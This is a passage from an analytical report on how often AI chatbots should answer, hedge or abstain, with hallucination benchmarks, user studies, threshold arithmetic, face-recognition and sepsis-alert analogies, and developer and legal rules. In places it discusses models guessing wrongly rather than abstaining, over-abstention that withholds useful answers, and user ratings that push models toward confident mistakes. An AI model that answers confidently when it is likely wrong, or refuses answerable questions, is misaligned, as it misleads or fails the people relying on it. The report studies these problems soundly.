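| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

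Claude Fable 5.1 guesses much more often than Gemini 4 Carbon. Per 100 questions, it gives about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.5. Gemini 4 Carbon's score stays above zero up to a penalty of about 13, and Claude Fable 5.1's up to about 3. In 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero at a penalty of 1.

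Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new leaderboard, at 4%. It must have got fewer than half the questions right, because otherwise its score would have put it in the top three. A model can also have a low rate because it has very little knowledge. On an earlier leaderboard for the original questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%.

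Because the hallucination rate's divisor excludes right answers, a strong model can improve and still score lower on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. If Claude Fable 5.1 turned one of its ten abstentions or partial answers per 100 questions into a right answer, its hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy makes up 10% of the index and the hallucination rate 5%. The extra right answer would add 0.10 points for accuracy and subtract 0.11 for the higher hallucination rate, so the index would fall slightly.

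These results are only a rough guide to how chatbots behave by default. The benchmark's prompt includes a statement that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, and most people never include one in their prompts. Consumer chatbots can also search the web, which should reduce both errors and abstentions. An abstention rate alone also isn't enough to determine a model's threshold, which takes an experiment like the one Kumaran and colleagues ran on GPT-4o and Gemma.

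### Different stakes in one conversation

No single default threshold can suit every question. Someone might ask a chatbot for help with a quiz, a roasting time, and then whether a painkiller is safe with their blood pressure tablets. If the quiz has no penalty for guessing, the threshold is 0%. If a wrong roasting time does as much harm as a right one does good, and abstaining does a fifth as much harm, the threshold is 40%. If a wrong answer about the tablets does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, and abstaining does no harm because a pharmacist is available, the threshold is 95%.

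These values are invented, but any realistic ones would differ widely. A trained-in threshold of 50% would withhold useful quiz guesses and also allow an answer about the tablets that has a 60% chance of being right. Sorting questions by topic would help only partly. A question about replacing flour with ground almonds looks like a cooking question, but it is also a medical one if a guest has a nut allergy, and the person may not mention the guest.

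In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly how important it was to know when a chatbot was not confident. The share who considered it important was 79% for health advice, 77% for legal matters, 59% for everyday needs such as recipes, and 42% for games and role-playing. The order fits the stakes, but these percentages don't show what error rate people would accept.

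### Whether people can use displayed confidence

If a chatbot displayed its confidence, people could apply their own threshold to each answer. This would work only if the display changed what they believed and did.

Ordinary chatbot replies convey little of the information a model has about how reliable its answers are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 people. In the first, participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Confidence scores based on the models' token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 75% to 78%, compared with 59% to 60% for the participants' estimates. On multiple-choice questions, those estimates were also generally too high.

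In the second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's estimates followed the wording closely. Longer explanations also raised their estimates but didn't help people spot mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues had assigned the wording regardless of the model's confidence, so they kept only the cases where the wording matched that confidence. Those estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

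Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people the right one, so to benefit they would have to look it up or ask someone else.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same replies from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong, and could look things up using links and a search box. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The other groups saw it for the whole reply, for each step of the reasoning, or for each word.

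| Uncertainty shown for | Final answers right | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 67% | 56% |
| Whole reply | 62% | 66% | No significant change |
| Each reasoning step | 65% | 67% | 32% |
| Each word | 65% | 73% | No significant change |

None of the displays made people's answers significantly more accurate. Showing uncertainty for each word made people agree with the AI more often, and showing it for each step made them check less. Some participants seem to have treated the detailed display as a substitute for checking. But the confidence scores were uncorrected and often too high, so the experiment tested how people use poor scores. With 48 people per group, it could also have missed a small gain in accuracy.

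In the largest experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots included a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or a sentence about how much the sources agreed. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated replies marked high confidence 3.77 for accuracy and those marked low confidence 3.62.

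That is a very small difference for a change from 85% to 30%, and percentages worked no better than the other formats. People distrusted the medical replies somewhat more, whichever display they saw. Once they learned whether the reply was right, the type of display no longer affected their trust, but a wrong reply lowered it by 1.4 points on average. Participants had no use for the answer and saw only one example, so they may have paid less attention to the confidence display than they would have if the question had been their own.

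They may also have been unsure what the number meant. In eight interviews before the experiment, some people took a percentage as the chance that the reply was right, and others as the share of the reply that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, and someone who reads "85%" that way will skip the check that the number was supposed to prompt.

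### How people react to abstentions

Users tend to dislike abstentions even when the alternative is a mistake. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate 18 replies each. Some people saw only right and wrong answers, and others also saw either a few or many abstentions. People were most satisfied with right answers, less satisfied with wrong ones, and least satisfied with abstentions, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones.

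Explaining an abstention, for instance by saying that the system couldn't find enough information, raised satisfaction when abstentions were rare but not when they were frequent. Abstaining didn't make a system more credible, since people rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

The participants had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, which probably made them more tolerant of mistakes. The abstentions were also curt. Still, the result matters for developers who train or select models using people's ratings, because those ratings could push the threshold well below what the harm from errors would justify.

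People who depend on the answers may see it differently. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), users of an assistant for policy research generally preferred "I don't know" to speculation in high-stakes work. One disagreed and said repeated abstentions would send them to Google. For that person, the main drawback of abstaining is the time it takes to search elsewhere.

No published experiment seems to have let chatbot users set the cutoff for abstention themselves. Villavicencio and colleagues came closest with their display of uncertainty for each word. It had an adjustable threshold, but this only controlled which words the software highlighted, and the researchers did not measure where people set it. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), researchers asked people playing a game with AI advisers how confident an adviser would have to be before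 they accepted its suggestion without evaluating it. Their answers could differ from the settings they would choose after experiencing the resulting mistakes and abstentions.

### Hedged answers

A chatbot can also give its best guess and say that it is unsure. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that this avoids much of the loss from abstaining. They simulated a model with a 25% error rate and well-calibrated confidence with an AUROC of 71%. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers. Per 100 questions, that gives up 39 right answers to avoid about 20 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for each wrong answer is roughly 2 or more. With an AUROC of 85%, the model still had to withhold about 28% of the right answers.

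The AUROC values they collected come mostly from older models. Gemini 4 Carbon's results suggest that some newer models can avoid most errors and still answer many hard questions, but those results don't show how many right answers the model withheld.

Hedging still requires thresholds, and it needs two of them. Suppose λ is 3, so that a model choosing only between answering and abstaining should answer above 75%. Suppose also that a hedge makes readers cautious enough to avoid four fifths of the harm from a wrong answer, but that they lose three tenths of the benefit of a right one because they check it or ignore it. A hedged answer is then worth

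0.7q − 0.2 × 3(1 − q) = 1.3q − 0.6.

This is above zero when q is more than about 46%, and a plain answer is better only when q is more than about 89%. The model should therefore abstain below 46%, hedge between 46% and 89%, and answer plainly above that. For the question about the tablets, where λ is 19, the same assumptions mean the model should hedge between 84% and 98%, so it should still abstain if it is 60% sure.

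All of this depends on readers responding to the hedge. If they ignore it, a hedged answer does as much harm as a plain one, and the threshold returns to 75%. The evidence that readers respond is mixed. "I am not sure" had a strong effect in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, while the confidence displays that Warren and colleagues tested had a weak one. The wording matters too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but...".

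A hedge must also vary with the model's confidence, since people learn nothing from one attached to every reply. Yona and colleagues want the wording to match how likely the model is to give the same answer if asked again. A model can estimate this likelihood without access to the correct answer, but hedges based on it won't flag mistakes that the model repeats every time, like the unanimous wrong answers on medical exams.

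Current benchmarks give developers little reason to train for good hedges. One grading example for AA-Omniscience uses a question about who first proposed a thought experiment in philosophy. The reply contains an admission of not knowing and two suggested names, one of which is correct. The grader has to count this as an abstention, so the reply earns 0, the same as a bare "I don't know."

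## Who should set the threshold: developers, operators or end users

Customers who can change a threshold may not choose it carefully. Amazon's Rekognition service scores how similar two faces are and reports a match when the score reaches an adjustable threshold. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes a July 2018 test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, with Amazon's default settings, to compare public photos of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. The software matched 28 members to photos of other people. Nearly 40% of these false matches were of people of color, who made up 20% of Congress.

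The default cutoff in Amazon's facial recognition technology was 80%. The Washington Times (2018) reported that Amazon first responded to the ACLU's criticism by saying this was acceptable for photos of hot dogs and chairs. Matt Wood, who ran Amazon's machine learning business, then wrote that 80% suited many general uses but that customers who needed highly accurate matches should use 99%, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). BGR's *Amazon's Response To Its Mugshot AI Labeling Congressmen As Criminals* (2018) quotes him as saying that public-safety users had to "pick appropriate confidence levels". Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* reports that Amazon also ran a similar search at 99% with more than 30 times as many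 faces and found no false matches of members of Congress.

Amazon's result is good evidence that the higher cutoff prevents false matches. But it doesn't show how many correct matches police would lose at 99%, because a cutoff that rejected every match would also produce no false ones.

The percentage is also easy to misread, because it measures similarity rather than the chance that a match is correct. All 28 matches in the ACLU's test were wrong. The test compared 535 politicians with 25,000 photos, or about 13 million pairs, so even two false matches per million would produce about 27. A police force using the same cutoff with a larger database should expect more false matches.

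Amazon knew that an 80% cutoff was too low for police work but left it as the default and relied on customers to read the documentation. It later said that police who used a cutoff below 99% were not necessarily using the software irresponsibly, so the 99% figure was a recommendation rather than a minimum. Wood thought it reasonable for the government to specify the cutoff.

### Sepsis alerts at four health systems

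Hospitals face a similar choice with the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical records company Epic Systems. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a cutoff. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. With a cutoff of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

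Changing the cutoff could have caught more cases or reduced false alarms, but not both. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUROC ranged from 47% to 83% across several outside tests. At a hospital where it was 47%, the score was no better than chance, so no cutoff would have made it useful.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. For comparison, they found the cutoff at each system that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The last column is calculated from their other figures.

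| Health system | Cutoff | AUROC | Alerted visits with sepsis | Visits with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 82% | 13% | 19% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 85% | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 37 | 90% | 25% | 8% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 92% | 20% | 5% |

If Michigan copied Emory's cutoff of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. To catch the same share of cases, Michigan would have to accept nearly seven false alarms for every correct alert, and Oregon about three. Whether seven is too many depends on how much staff time each alarm takes and how much patients gain from earlier treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality.

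Rekognition and the sepsis model differ from language models in that each does a single task, while a chatbot gets questions about almost anything. They also have no "I don't know" output. Below the cutoff, Rekognition reports no match and the sepsis model raises no alert, which people may mistake for a negative result. Still, a language model's developer, operator and end user are in much the same position as the people involved with these systems, because the relevant knowledge is divided. The company that makes the score doesn't know how each customer will use it, the customer may not have tested the cutoff, and the person who suffers from a mistake may have no say.

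### The case for developers

A developer can test a model on far more questions than any one customer can, and can train it to report better-calibrated confidence. The developer also sets the default, which many people will never change, and can refuse settings that are reckless for a particular use. Amazon could have required police customers to use a threshold of at least 99%, which would have protected people who had no dealings with Amazon or the police.

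But the developer usually can't tell how much harm a mistake would do. In the earlier clinical example, the right threshold for a drug-dose question depended on whether a pharmacist was available. This is a strong argument against letting the developer choose the exact threshold for every question, but a weaker one against letting it set a minimum, which only has to rule out settings that no reasonable operator would need.

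Commercial pressure is a harder objection to answer. People in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues liked abstentions even less than wrong answers, so a developer that wants satisfied users has a reason to lower the threshold. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and other phrasing in response to user feedback. This doesn't show that OpenAI lowered the threshold, because many caveats are useless and the company says the update also made answers more accurate. To find out, outsiders would need the model's coverage and error rate on the same questions before and after the change.

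Developers don't always give in to the pressure to have models answer rather than abstain. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, for example, abstained far more often than the older o4-mini. A developer could make its choice of threshold easier to judge by publishing coverage and accuracy at several thresholds, which would also help operators choose their own.

A developer can alter a threshold's effect by changing the model, even if someone else set the threshold. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for two ChatGPT settings because users preferred faster replies. It also unintentionally reduced the thinking time for a third setting, which it restored on February 4. Less time to reason can lower q even when the question and the threshold stay the same. In March, ChatGPT conversations that had used GPT-5.1 continued automatically on newer models. A cutoff calibrated on one model may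 not suit its replacement, so operators need notice of such changes and time to test the new version.

### The case for operators

An operator knows what happens after the model answers or abstains. A pharmacy chain knows whether a pharmacist is on duty, and a law firm knows who checks a draft. Operators can also collect calibration questions from their own customers. This helps because a cutoff chosen on one set of questions often works badly on another, as Moon's did when moved from TriviaQA to PopQA. The same problem appears with real patients in the four health systems, whose cutoffs ranged from 14 to 37.

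However, many operators don't do this testing. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version of Epic's model, despite its poor results in several outside tests. A developer could require a local test before letting an operator lower the default threshold. A small clinic might not have the few hundred graded questions such a test needs, and would then have to keep the default.

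An operator may also ignore harm to other people. Suppose a correct face match is worth 1 to a police force, while a false match does 1 unit of harm to the force and 8 to the person misidentified. Abstaining has a value of 0. If the force counts only its own harm, its best threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Counting everyone's harm gives 9/(1 + 9), or 90%. Better calibration data won't close that gap, because the force has estimated q correctly but left out most of H. Legal liability could close it by making the force pay for the harm, and so could a minimum threshold that the force can't lower.

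Competition is less likely to help. OpenAI (2025) explained in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, that it gives businesses broad freedom because those that restrict their users too much will be less competitive. Competition may therefore discourage over-abstention, but it does nothing to discourage answering too often if customers prefer a confident mistake to "I don't know," especially if the mistake harms someone who isn't a customer.

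### The case for end users

The person asking usually knows best whether they can ask anyone else, and often bears the consequences of a mistake. People also differ in what they accept, as users of the policy research assistant in *Learning from AVA* did, so a single setting can't suit everyone.

But few people can judge what a cutoff of 80% would do. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues disagreed about what a displayed percentage meant. Someone choosing a threshold would have the same difficulty, and would also have to guess how many useful answers a stricter setting would withhold.

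End users could set the threshold without choosing a percentage. A chatbot asked about medication could ask whether they can reach a pharmacist tonight, or whether they will check the answer before acting on it, and software could calculate the threshold from their answers. People can answer such questions without understanding calibration. They could lie to make the chatbot respond more often, but they could do the same with a slider by moving it to its lowest setting.

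Harm to third parties is a better reason to limit the user's choice. Someone who asks about a medicine for a child or posts the answer in a public forum is deciding for other people. Requests for a stricter threshold need fewer limits because the user is usually the one who goes without an answer when the model abstains more often. But a carer who sets a 99% threshold could delay help for a patient who would have been better off with an imperfect answer.

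### A layered scheme

These arguments support dividing the decision. The developer sets a minimum threshold, the operator sets a default and a range above that minimum, and the user chooses within the range. If the user asks for a threshold outside the range, the software applies the nearest one allowed.

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot that answers questions about nonprescription medicines, and the developer requires a threshold of at least 50% for such questions. A right answer is worth 1 to every customer, but the harm of a wrong answer (H) and the harm of abstaining (A) vary. For an ordinary adult who can ask a pharmacist, H is 4 and A is 0, so the best threshold is 80%. When the pharmacy is closed, A rises to 1 and the best threshold falls to 60%. For a pregnant customer who can ask a pharmacist, H is 19 and A is 0, so the best threshold is 95%. The chain therefore allows thresholds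 from 60% to 95%, with a default of 80%.

The next table applies these thresholds to the ten questions from the start of the report, which have chances of a right answer ranging from 0.95 down to 0.2. All the harm values are invented, and the scores are expected totals for the ten questions.

| Customer | Score at t = 60% | At t = 80% | At t = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, pharmacy open | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
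| Adult, pharmacy closed | −4.0 | −4.5 | −8.25 |
| Pregnant customer, pharmacy open | −18.0 | −6.0 | 0.0 |

The default threshold of 80% is half a point worse than the best setting for the adult with no pharmacist, but six points worse for the pregnant customer. If she chose "answer more often" on a simple slider, she would lose 18 points. The chatbot should therefore ask about pregnancy and raise the lowest threshold she can choose to 95%, while leaving the other customers' range unchanged.

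The developer's minimum would matter if the chain set its threshold at 20% to avoid disappointing anyone. The chatbot would then answer all ten questions, with 3.8 expected mistakes, and the adult with a pharmacist would score −9.0. A minimum of 50% would limit the chatbot to seven questions and the loss to 1.5 points. The adult would still do better with a chatbot that always abstained, so the operator has to choose a sensible threshold above the minimum.

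A single minimum is difficult to set because it has to cover very different situations. If the developer raised it to 75% to protect customers from careless operators, the chatbot would withhold too much from the adult who has nobody to ask. A minimum low enough for people with no other help may be too low to protect everyone else. Developers can reduce this conflict by setting separate minimums for particular uses, such as police searches, but then they need to know how each operator is using the model.

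All the layers also depend on the same confidence score. If the model reports confidence 20 points above its true chance of being right, the default of 80% works like 60%, and the developer's minimum of 50% works like 30%. Dividing the decision among three parties doesn't protect against that error, so someone has to test the score on questions like those customers ask.

The scheme is safest in software outside the model. Most models that Moon tested barely responded to changes in a threshold stated in the prompt, so a user's choice might have no effect there. A minimum trained into the weights can't vary between uses. Mohamadi and colleagues also found that asking again often turns an abstention into an answer. An external threshold has the same weakness if the software scores each attempt separately, so the software should treat repeated attempts as one question. If the model's weights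 are public, an operator can run it without the developer's software, and the minimum would have to be enforced by contract or law.

### What operators and users can control now

Rekognition and the sepsis model give the customer a score and a cutoff. Language model services generally return text, and some also return token probabilities. In 2025, OpenAI's API provided these probabilities for some models but not for its reasoning models, and Anthropic's provided none. Operators without these probabilities have to rely on the model's stated confidence or on agreement between its replies.

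ChatGPT users have fewer ways to set a threshold. OpenAI lets them choose how long some models think, which may change how often the answers are right but does not let them choose when the model should abstain. They can ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, which under the October 2025 Model Spec it should give only when a user or a business explicitly asks. They would then have to apply a threshold themselves to a number that may be poorly calibrated.

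### What developers' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec already has layers of authority. Its "developers" are businesses that build on OpenAI's models, which this report calls operators. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI's fixed rules came first, followed by the operator's instructions and then the user's. Below those were guidelines, which an operator or user could override implicitly through context.

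The section on expressing uncertainty was one of these guidelines. It told the model to communicate uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does, and to be more careful when a wrong answer could do serious harm. It also ranked five outcomes from best to worst:

- a confident right answer
- a hedged right answer
- no answer
- a hedged wrong answer
- a confident wrong answer

This ranking doesn't determine a threshold. If a confident right answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0, the ranking requires only that a confident wrong answer score below zero. A penalty of 0.01 points would give a threshold of about 1%, and a penalty of 100 points would give one of about 99%. The instruction to consider the stakes correctly indicates which way to move the threshold, but not by how much.

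An example in the same document shows why a model may have options besides answering and abstaining. A user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI marks both "I can't answer that" and a guess of ibuprofen as violations. In the good reply, the model says that the label is unclear and asks for the medicine's name. Giving the name takes the user a few seconds and avoids the risk of a wrong guess.

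An August 2026 update to OpenAI's Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises, according to the release notes. On October 29, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. OpenAI still sets the boundaries, operators direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits both set. Most rules remain defaults that users and operators can change, and OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

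Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority essentially unchanged. The new guidance on context may affect abstention more. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. This applies to most questions a chatbot gets, because people rarely state a threshold. For example, if a user has mentioned blood pressure tablets, the model has a reason to be more careful with a later question about painkillers.

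Inferring a threshold from context could also go wrong, for example if a model took a user's impatience with caveats as permission to guess. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency. The model should point out consequences that the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. If it is unsure of an answer, it could say so and ask whether the user still wants its best guess. The user can then accept the risk knowingly, as long as it doesn't fall mainly on someone else.

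Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes a similar division of authority. Anthropic sets the outer limits, operators adjust the model's behavior within them, and users make further adjustments that the operator allows. Anthropic also asks for calibrated uncertainty and warns that an unhelpful reply is not automatically safe. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the Model Spec's emphasis on rules. Both documents specify who may adjust the model, but neither gives a numerical threshold for abstention, such as an acceptable error rate.

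### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers and operators of "high-risk" systems, which include some systems used in policing, employment and medicine. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must make it appropriately accurate and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it and override its output. The operator must follow the instructions and assign oversight to competent people. For remote face identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the operator acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police.

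The Act sets no numerical threshold, but it affects who can change one, because an operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A change the provider planned for in its original assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification. A provider could therefore assess a range of thresholds in advance and let operators choose within it, much as in the layered scheme.

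Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties start on August 2, 2026 for listed uses such as policing, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system just because someone asks it a medical question. Separate rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, require developers to disclose their models' capabilities and limits to companies that build on them.

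In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer generally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Moving the operating point, the cutoff at which a device reports a finding, can have such an effect even if the model stays the same, because it changes the balance between missed cases and false alarms. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan that specifies future changes and how it will test them. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A plan could cover moving the cutoff between tested limits. A hospital that wanted a setting outside those limits would need the manufacturer to show that the setting was safe.
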